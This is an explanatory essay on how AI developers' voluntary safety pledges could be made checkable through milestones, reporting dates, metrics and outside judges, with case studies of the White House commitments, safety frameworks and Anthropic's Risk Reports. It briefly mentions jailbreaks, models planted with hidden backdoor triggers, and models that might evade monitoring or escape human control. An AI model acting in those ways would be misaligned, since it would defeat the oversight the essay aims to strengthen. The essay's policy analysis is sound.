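# Proposals to add milestones, reporting dates and metrics to AI safety pledges

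## What AI safety pledges say and what they leave out

An AI safety pledge is a public promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence to limit the harm its systems could do. Most of the best-known developers have made such promises since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. The promises range from testing a model before release and guarding it against theft to stopping work on a model that proves too dangerous. Many are open-ended, meaning that they lack a date, a measure of success or an identifiable product, so an outsider cannot show that a company has broken them. A pledge is checkable if an outsider can judge at a known time, from evidence that will be available, whether the company did what it promised. Watchdog groups, researchers, legislators and some of the companies have proposed ways to make open-ended pledges checkable, mostly by adding milestones,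 reporting dates and metrics.

### Who promises what

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all sixteen companies on their conduct. In the three-page text, the signatories promise to red-team their models, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to share what they learn about risks. They also promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Finally, they commit to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models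 can and cannot do, research societal risks, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. In the July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

Ten months later, in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models. This broader group of signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI of France and Samsung; the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 organisations. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below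 those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. These promises are fairly definite, but others are much looser. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies will "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk and assign "sufficient resources" to it, and the words "as appropriate" occur four times in eight paragraphs.

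A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. Most of these policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of them, meaning that the company applies a certain safeguard if tests find that a model has a certain dangerous ability. For instance, a model that could give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon would trigger tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*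 (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve such policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight.

An if-then commitment replaces the date with a trigger. This makes sense when nobody knows in which year a dangerous ability will appear, but the commitment then depends on how precisely the company has described the trigger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. They found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most of the companies also use phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development.

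### The four missing parts

To tell whether a company has kept a promise, an outsider needs four things: something the company must deliver or bring about, a deadline, a measure of how much is enough, and a judge outside the company who can see the evidence and decide.

In the first White House commitment, the one on red-teaming, the companies "commit to advancing ongoing research in AI safety" without saying what they will produce. A published paper, a software tool, a university grant or an internal memo could all count. "Advancing" has no amount attached, so one paper would satisfy the commitment as well as a hundred. "Ongoing" is the most serious problem, because it refers to work already under way when the companies signed. A company that changed nothing could therefore claim to comply, and the promise has no end point. The companies narrow the research to two topics, the interpretability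 of AI systems (the study of how they arrive at their outputs) and their robustness against misuse, but do not say how much work they will do on either. Nor did they appoint anyone to decide whether the research had advanced.

The second example comes from the seventh commitment, on societal risks: "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The same sentence also covers AI safety research, privacy, the protection of children and the proactive management of risk. Trust and safety teams are the employees who deal with abuse of a company's products, so the commitment at least outlines a result, which is a team with some power. But "generally" weakens the promise, and "empowering" could mean a larger budget, a seat at the meeting where executives decide on a release, or a veto over that release. Without a date, it is also unclear whether a company that built up its team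 in 2023 and cut it a year later broke the commitment.

Wang and colleagues had to devise their own measure for this item. They looked for a company document that identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. "Protecting children" was harder to score. Meta has a partnership with two child-protection organisations, but end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They still gave Meta the point because the commitment set no standard for weighing the encryption against the partnership.

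The sixth commitment is much better. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". It lists what each report should cover, including the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment sets no calendar date, but model releases are public, so anyone can see the breach if a company releases a model without a report. The list serves as a rough measure, and any competent reader can check the public reports against it.

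Even this pledge leaves companies room to avoid disclosure. It doesn't define "significant", and a company may withhold results on dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible. The scope clause matters more. In July 2023, the commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so a company whose new model only matched its rivals' owed no report. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compared a new model with the company's own most advanced model. A company could still argue that it owed no report, but it would have to do so in public, about a specific model and missing document.

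### Why companies write openly

The best reason for leaving deadlines out of safety pledges is that nobody can promise a discovery. The White House text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues, who are otherwise highly critical of discretionary wording, accept that it may be pragmatic under technical uncertainty. This is a sound argument against promising results by a set date. A developer cannot responsibly promise to understand the inner workings of its models by a certain June, but it can promise to publish by then what it tried, what it spent and what it found. Scientific uncertainty does not justify leaving out that commitment.

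Legal exposure is probably another reason the pledges are vague, though the evidence is indirect. Between July and September 2023, as eight more companies joined, the words "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" were added to the first two commitments. In the first, the phrase reads like a lawyer's addition, because it awkwardly qualifies the companies' belief in the importance of red-teaming instead of anything they will do. Sharing information with competitors also carried a legal risk. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* mentions earlier worries among researchers that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety. The incentive to be vague has grown since then, because California's SB 53 provides for fines on large developers that violate their own frameworks, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

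A company that commits to a costly safeguard may lose ground to one that does not, and the public benefits less from the safeguard if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats this as a coordination problem that the companies acknowledge. Some have written it into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could lower standards across the industry. Competition also explains some of the secrecy. The Seoul signatories promised transparency but exempted sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. They also exempted anything that would increase risk if disclosed, such as details that might help someone steal model weights.

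Another reason the pledges lack detail is that one text had to suit many signatories, and wording that all of them can accept tends to require little change from any of them. The White House commitments applied in nearly the same words to OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and to companies that largely do not develop models. The first seven signatories also disagreed on some questions. Meta had released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and modify, while most of the others were more cautious. Ee and O'Brien found no detail in the announcement on how a company should decide whether to release a model this way.

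### Why critics object

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and work across several legal systems. But they object that a public promise can create the impression of significant action while nothing changes, and that the White House commitments included no way to monitor what companies did. The companies then assessed their own compliance. Meta counted its public releases of information about its models as fulfilling the commitment to share information with other companies and governments. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, but had to write their own rules for judging them.

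Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies promised to red-team their models but did not explain how the results would affect decisions about release. A company could find a serious danger, publish it and release the model anyway without breaking the commitment. Stelling and colleagues similarly object that the safety frameworks are vague, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word. They think the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's internal practice than to holding it to account. Bengio and colleagues add that there are no standardised external audits of compliance, and that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds common in aviation or nuclear power.

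Wang and colleagues argue that a commitment can be precise and still leave a company free to choose its methods. They want each commitment to state a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion, with the technical detail in an appendix if necessary. This seems the right answer to most of the case for open wording. It is less helpful with the worry about rivals, since making a promise precise doesn't make it easier to keep when competitors have made none.

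### The position in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside reviewers examined evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of the four now made the pause depend on what competitors were doing. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members have similar concerns. Their sympathies matter less for this finding than they would for a grade, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. Stelling and colleagues had already reported in December 2025 that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and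 that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adjustment from a retreat.

The main devices for making pledges checkable each supply some of the missing parts, or deal with the cost of supplying them:

- A reporting date is a day by which a developer must give an account of its progress, whatever that progress has been.
- A dated deliverable, or milestone, is a specific product or state of affairs that a developer promises by a stated day, as Anthropic did in its Frontier Safety Roadmap of 2026.
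- An interim target is a quantified goal for a nearer date on the way to a distant one, a device familiar from corporate promises to reach net-zero emissions.
- An input figure is a number for what a developer puts into safety work, such as money, staff or computing power.
- Safety indicators, which the chemical industry uses to manage its plants, are either lagging (they measure harm or failure that has already happened) or leading (they measure whether the safeguards are in place and working).
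- A framework law, such as SB 53, obliges developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it.
- A statutory calendar fixes when a company must report to an authority or submit to an audit.
- An outside judge, for instance an auditor or a regulator, takes the verdict away from the company that made the promise.
- A comply-or-explain rule lets a developer depart from a standard if it publishes its reasons, which keeps a fixed commitment from becoming a trap when circumstances change.

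## What makes a pledge checkable

The parts missing from the White House pledges, together with a rule for changing the terms, give five conditions for a checkable pledge:

1. It names a product, an action or a quantity that an outsider would recognise.
2. It has a date, or a trigger that outsiders can see, such as the release of a model.
3. Evidence of what the company did will be available at that time.
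4. Someone other than the company will give the verdict.
5. It includes a rule for changing the terms.

A pledge can meet four of these five conditions and still be nearly useless. This is easiest to see by writing a pledge that meets all five and then removing them one at a time.

### Taking out one condition at a time

In the fourth White House commitment, the companies promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses in their AI systems, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding the systems to an existing bug bounty programme. A checkable version might read:

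> By 31 March 2027, the company will open a programme that pays at least $5,000 to anyone who reports a new way round the safeguards of its most capable model. Every quarter it will publish the rules and the number of reports and payments. The security laboratory at University X will state by 31 July whether the programme fits this description. The company may change these terms only if it publishes the old text, the new text and its reasons 30 days in advance.

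If a pledge names a date but no specific product, a company could promise to "strengthen its work with outside researchers" by 31 March and keep that promise by setting up a new email address. The companies' actual commitment to the White House was almost as loose. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

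A company cannot be late in meeting a pledge that has no date. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that it is "actively researching approaches" to models that might escape human control. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework does not specify the approaches or when they might be ready.

Without evidence, nobody outside the company can tell whether the programme exists or pays well. Many security pledges have this problem. The White House signatories promised programmes to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal model weights, yet Wang and colleagues found public evidence of one at no more than two of the sixteen companies. Some of the secrecy is justified, but an auditor can inspect the evidence in confidence and publish a verdict.

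When nobody has the authority to judge whether a pledge has been kept, readers can reach opposite conclusions. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded issues with its models, contrary to the commitment. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks on both of their bounty indicators. OpenAI may have changed the programme in between, but the commitment's wording is loose enough to support either verdict on the same programme, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. Much larger promises have the same gap. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who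 would decide.

Finally, without a rule for changes, the company can rewrite the pledge the day before the deadline. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that several conditions had disappeared. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version refers only to "historical rates", with no number or baseline period. The same revision replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's February 2025 version committed it to outside red-teaming of its safeguards, but the August version said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted copies of its publications. The companies published no reasons alongside these changes. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February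 2026. A duty to give reasons wouldn't have stopped that change, but the explanation does let outsiders judge it.

### Inputs, processes and outcomes

A pledge can concern what a company puts into safety work, how it does that work, or what the work achieves. The five conditions apply to all three, but they are much easier to meet for inputs and processes than for outcomes.

OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey include a good example of an input pledge. In March 2026 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation pledged to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months. The sum and the date are clear, but the money comes from a larger commitment that covers health research as well as "AI resilience", and OpenAI's answer gives no split between them. The foundation could therefore keep its promise while spending only a small part of the money on AI safety.

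Process pledges cover things like how often a company tests its models and who reviews the results. Some companies already make precise pledges of this kind. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for the frequency of its evaluations because it tied them to both fixed intervals and increases in computing power. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. A company can keep such a pledge, however, by running poor tests on time. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review has a similar limit, as it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

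Outcome pledges are closest to what the public wants from safety work. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scored above 10% on their criterion for such numerical targets. A company can decide how many tests to run, but it cannot fully control the results. The success rate also depends heavily on who writes the attacks, so a company that tests only old, well-known jailbreaks could report a very low rate.

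In the same study, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gives some idea of how far companies could go now. The combined score was 75% for risk governance, which is mostly about who decides, reviews and reports, but only 39% for risk analysis, which includes defining an acceptable level of risk and setting measurable thresholds. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas risk analysis may need methods that nobody has developed yet. If so, companies have little excuse for vague pledges about process, though they have more for vague pledges about outcomes.

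### What vagueness does to a judge

To score companies strictly on the vague White House commitments, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using verbatim excerpts from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents contained sufficient evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The mean was 53.3% and the median 50%.

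Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them before the team settled their differences. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because random answers would match on about half of the yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

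The seventh commitment, on societal risks, was the hardest to score. Twelve of the sixteen companies got the point for advancing AI safety research, including Apple, which earned only four points overall. Yet only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, an equally vague promise. The scoring rules must explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues set a demanding test for the teams but generally accepted a constructive step for the rest of the commitment. Other judges could have failed most of the twelve on research or passed many more companies on their teams.

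Some high scores also mean very little. The commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images had the best average, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models satisfied it by default. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 83.9%. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same US government consortium. The lowest average was for the security of model weights, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The gap matches the difference in Palantir's score, which is zero in the introduction and full marks in the score tables.

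Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring each commitment to a particular company or to its role in the supply chain, which would prevent a company from scoring on a promise that doesn't apply to it. They also want companies to report publicly on what they did for each commitment. As a model, they point to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and matches them to its actions. The page makes the commitments easier for outsiders to check, though Anthropic still chooses which actions to count.

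### Scoring the promises themselves

Stelling and colleagues assessed how much companies had promised by scoring twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. A phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

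These scores are poor, but the benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries that have managed serious hazards for decades. The more useful figure is 54%, the score an imaginary company would get by adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion. That is three times the median and requires only promises that companies have already made, so immature science is unlikely to fully explain the typical score. Still, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. An ambitious promise may be easy to make for a company whose models are unlikely to become dangerous enough to trigger it.

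Two details affect how to read the ranking. SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and outside experts give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), and Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable, and that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

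This supports the findings of Stelling and colleagues but does not independently confirm them. The institute took its four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, though the reviewers did their own grading.

### Documents and conduct

None of these studies can establish how safely a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. A company could also get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, but the Future of Life Institute, which also looks at testing, research and incidents, put Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 to 1.32. Even the institute has to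 assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, but the companies had promised public reports only in the sixth commitment. A high score may not show that the pledge had an effect, because the company might have done the same without it. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

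Counting kept promises also rewards companies for making vague ones. A company that promises to "advance" something will almost always keep its word, while one that promises a number by a date will sometimes miss, so a simple tally makes the first look more reliable. Scoring precision corrects this, but then a company can gain credit for commitments it later ignores. A fair rating should score both precision and follow-through, and treat an honestly reported miss on a hard target more favorably than success on an empty one.

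### Milestones and expected timelines

Some safety work has to be ready before a certain kind of model exists. To address this, one of Stelling and colleagues' criteria is that a company has credible plans to develop "assurance processes", meaning ways to produce evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm. In practice, such a plan needs technical milestones with estimates of when the company must reach them.

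The company has to set its deadline by working backwards from a forecast of its future models, rather than estimating forward from today as in an ordinary project plan. Suppose it expects that by the end of 2028 it will train a model that can evade its monitoring, and it needs six months to test a new detection method. The method then has to exist by the middle of 2028. If models improve faster than expected, the deadline moves earlier. Outsiders can check whether the work is on schedule and whether the forecast still looks right, which they cannot do if the company promises only to have the method "when needed".

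Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon scored highest on this criterion, at 25%. Four other companies scored 10% and the remaining four scored zero. Stelling and colleagues found that the leading companies described an intention to develop such processes, or research in progress, but gave no details of how they would achieve this. It was also unclear whether the processes had to be in place before a model came close to the dangerous level. The Anthropic policy they scored predates the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap.

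In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how much of their safety frameworks they had put into practice. Five of the nine companies responded. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", and Z.ai had no published framework. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". The Institute asks companies that choose this option to list the unfinished parts and give an expected timeline, but neither company's published answer includes a timeline. OpenAI didn't have to give one, because the Institute doesn't request timelines from companies that are less far along. The Institute could ask every company with unfinished work for a timeline in its next edition.

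### One pledge in three versions

Take the White House pledge to advance AI safety research, and within it the work on interpretability. The first step is to add a date and some evidence:

> By 31 January each year, the company will publish an account of its interpretability research in the previous year, including the number of full-time researchers and a list of the papers and tools it released.

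A company that pledges to publish a report every 1 February on its research into a particular safety topic has made a checkable commitment. If no report appears by that date, anyone can see that the company has broken the pledge. The pledge doesn't require any particular amount of research, so a report that two people worked on the topic and released nothing would comply. But such a report would be embarrassing, and readers could compare it with the previous year's. The company takes on almost no scientific risk, so refusing this kind of pledge is hard to justify.

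A second version adds a product and a test:

> By 30 June 2027, the company will release a tool that searches a model for hidden triggers, which are phrases that switch off the model's safeguards. The company will test the tool on 20 models in which a separate team has planted a trigger, and will publish how many triggers the tool finds, whatever the result.

The company now has to build a tool and measure how well it works. An internal memo or an unrelated paper would no longer be enough. The company still doesn't promise success, since a tool that finds three of 20 triggers satisfies the pledge if the company publishes that result. The main weakness is that the company designs its own test. Its second team could plant triggers that are easy to find, perhaps without meaning to, and management could move the date in May.

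The third version promises a result and takes the verdict away from the company:

> By 30 June 2027, the tool will find the trigger in at least 16 of 20 models prepared by University X. The university will keep the triggers secret until the test is over and publish the result by 31 July. Until the tool passes, the company will not cite its results as evidence that a model is safe to release. The company may change the date or the number only if it publishes the old terms, the new terms and its reasons 60 days in advance.

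This pledge meets all five conditions and attaches a consequence to failure. The company could make an honest effort and still fail, because the goal may turn out to be impossible by June 2027. It therefore has a reason to set a target it can easily meet, such as 16 when its tool already finds 17. A tool that passes by finding planted triggers may also miss triggers that arise in other ways.

The second version is better for a method that nobody has tried. Its published result would show how hard the problem is, and the company and its critics could then argue about a sensible number for the third version.

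## Reporting dates: voluntary progress reports at fixed intervals

A reporting date requires a company to report on its work by a certain day, even if the work has gone badly. If its research stalls, the company would miss a deadline for results, but it can still meet a reporting date by describing the stall.

### How a date creates pressure

If a company sets no date for reporting on a pledge, outsiders can't tell what its silence means. A company that hasn't mentioned its interpretability research for a year may have dropped it or may be about to publish. If a report is due on a known day, outsiders can see when the company misses it. Anthropic has a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, with a summary that it updated on 23 July 2026. Readers can tell from that date how old the summary is, but not when to expect the next update.

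The second report adds to the pressure, because a company that reports twelve full-time researchers one year and seven the next can expect questions. Managers know this, so anyone who proposes switching off a costly safeguard has to consider how the company will explain it in the next report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company either to keep its safeguards in line with their descriptions in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report.

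### What Anthropic must report

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, promising to publish one every three to six months, in the same revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its unilateral pause commitment. It had produced a similar document in May 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing the revision, says the earlier document helped the company understand the risks as well as explain them to the public.

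Developers usually publish a system card, or model card, when they release a model. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess all its public models together. It must report each model's test results and safeguards, then assess how much risk remains from each main threat, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon. It must also give an overall verdict and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The report must review safeguards that changed since the last report, decisions to use new models inside the company, and any missed goals from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap.

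The rules on internal models matter because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Anthropic must include an internal model in its report if it decides that the model's risks significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. The comparison covers risks from automated research and from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic must automatically include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

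The August 2026 report covers one such model, which Anthropic calls only Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi, says that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Because Anthropic had not released Model 2, the public would not have learned about it from a system card issued at release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, give this coverage of internal models as one of their main reasons for welcoming the reports. They add that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

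Under its policy, Anthropic may withhold material from the public version for reasons including legal compliance and the protection of its intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to briefly justify each one. In its first report, Anthropic listed an appendix in the table of contents but withheld both its title and its contents, so readers can't tell whether the missing material matters.

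### The first two reports

Anthropic's two Risk Reports known by December 2026 are dated 24 February and 14 August 2026. The second came ten days before the six-month deadline, and the third is due by 14 February 2027.

The August report describes the company as it stood on 15 July, 30 days before publication. Anthropic had only just allowed itself a gap this long, in a revision that took effect on 8 July. It said it wanted the reports to be thorough, which is harder if staff must add very recent developments at short notice. That is reasonable, and Anthropic recorded the change in a public log. But the policy lets the company publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so it could also lengthen the reporting interval shortly before a report was due. An earlier post by thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy.

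The best evidence for regular progress reports is a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that the company had filters to block conversations about biological weapons, but an internal setting switched them off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. It also stopped the system from logging alerts. The gap began in May 2025 and lasted eleven months, affecting about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges.

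Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the old exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

The filters were therefore still off when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. The report was on time, but the company didn't yet know about this large gap in one of its main safeguards. By August it knew, and it discussed the failure, as its own rules required for noteworthy departures from the practices it had described. It acknowledged that similar failures might exist undiscovered. It also raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but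 not negligible". Anthropic might have disclosed the failure without a reporting date, but the date gave it an occasion to do so and an earlier assessment to correct.

Comparing the two reports is harder where Anthropic changed its definitions. In February, its threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company revised this wording in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI tools that merely make up for a slowdown from other causes don't count as crossing the threshold. The February and August verdicts on automated research therefore rest on slightly different definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists such changes in its introduction, which helps. When a company changes a definition, it could also give its next verdict under both the old and new wording.

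Such definitions can affect the conclusion. In its outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Punctual but empty

A developer that promises a safety report every six months could keep its promise without telling readers anything new. For example, it could publish eight pages on the last permitted day, saying that it continues to invest in safety, has strengthened its processes and considers its risks well managed.

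Anthropic would find it difficult to publish a report that empty under its current policy, because it has to address each required topic and readers would notice a missing one. But it could write very little about each. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The most useful protection may be inside the company, because Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. Until July 2026, the policy promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance.

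A promise to report every year, with no list of required topics, gives a company more room to choose what it reports. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promises to report yearly on its progress towards its charter, though the foreword doesn't set a date. The report has three pages on the technical problems of AI safety, alongside chapters on law, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of benefits, while the August Risk Report has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. A longer report isn't necessarily more candid, but a company can easily fill three pages a year with good news.

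A better promise would specify some of the questions each report must answer, as well as its date. For example, a company could promise to state in every report which safeguards had been off for more than a day since the last report, and for how long. A later discovery could prove an answer of "none" false, unlike a claim that the company has "strengthened its processes". A company can still give a wrong answer in good faith, as Anthropic would have done in the contractor case if it had asked itself in February which filters were off.

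### Who chooses the questions

When each company designs its own report, readers can compare its successive reports but will struggle to compare it with its rivals. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary reporting framework for the code in February 2025. It gives every participating organisation the same questionnaire and publishes the answers, so omissions are easier to spot when another company has answered the question. Laws such as SB 53 go further by making some reports compulsory.

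Whoever writes a common questionnaire still has to know what to ask. METR's June 2025 post *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* sets out its views on what information would make those risks visible. METR later collected information of this kind from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a Frontier Risk Report on the danger that AI systems escape human control.

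A METR employee who worked on that project describes its difficulties on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about the risk, then write questions with an obvious connection to that argument. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form other than English, but not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the plans. Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers before METR received them. Because the companies could also redact what they had shared, for several months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group later talked to more colleagues, they raised considerations it had missed.

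The contractor failure illustrates the same problem, since an outsider would hardly have thought to ask whether one internal setting disabled both the filters and their alarms. An open-ended duty to report departures from earlier descriptions is more likely to reveal such a failure, if the company finds it. The best report probably needs both fixed questions that allow comparison and broad ones that can reveal unexpected information.

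The blog post argues for total research transparency, a much more radical measure taken from a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly. Outsiders could see almost everything that a company's AI researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Scientists wouldn't need to guess beforehand which facts would matter, and they could check directly whether a company followed a rule. If this worked, periodic reports would be much less important.

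The companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The post concedes this and expects a more limited system built on outside auditing. A reporting date gives outsiders far less information, but a company can adopt one without waiting for a treaty or for its competitors.

### What the reports cost

Frequent reporting takes time from the work a company is supposed to report on. Anthropic had a similar problem with a rule in its first safety policy that required it to test its models at least every three months. In an October 2024 entry in its policy log, Anthropic said that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that the extra time had made the tests better. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their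 methods.

In the same log entry, Anthropic admitted that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low, but this problem is potentially more serious than finishing a good test three days late, because a weaker test could miss a dangerous ability. A strict calendar makes lateness easy to see and may encourage staff to accept a weaker test to finish on time.

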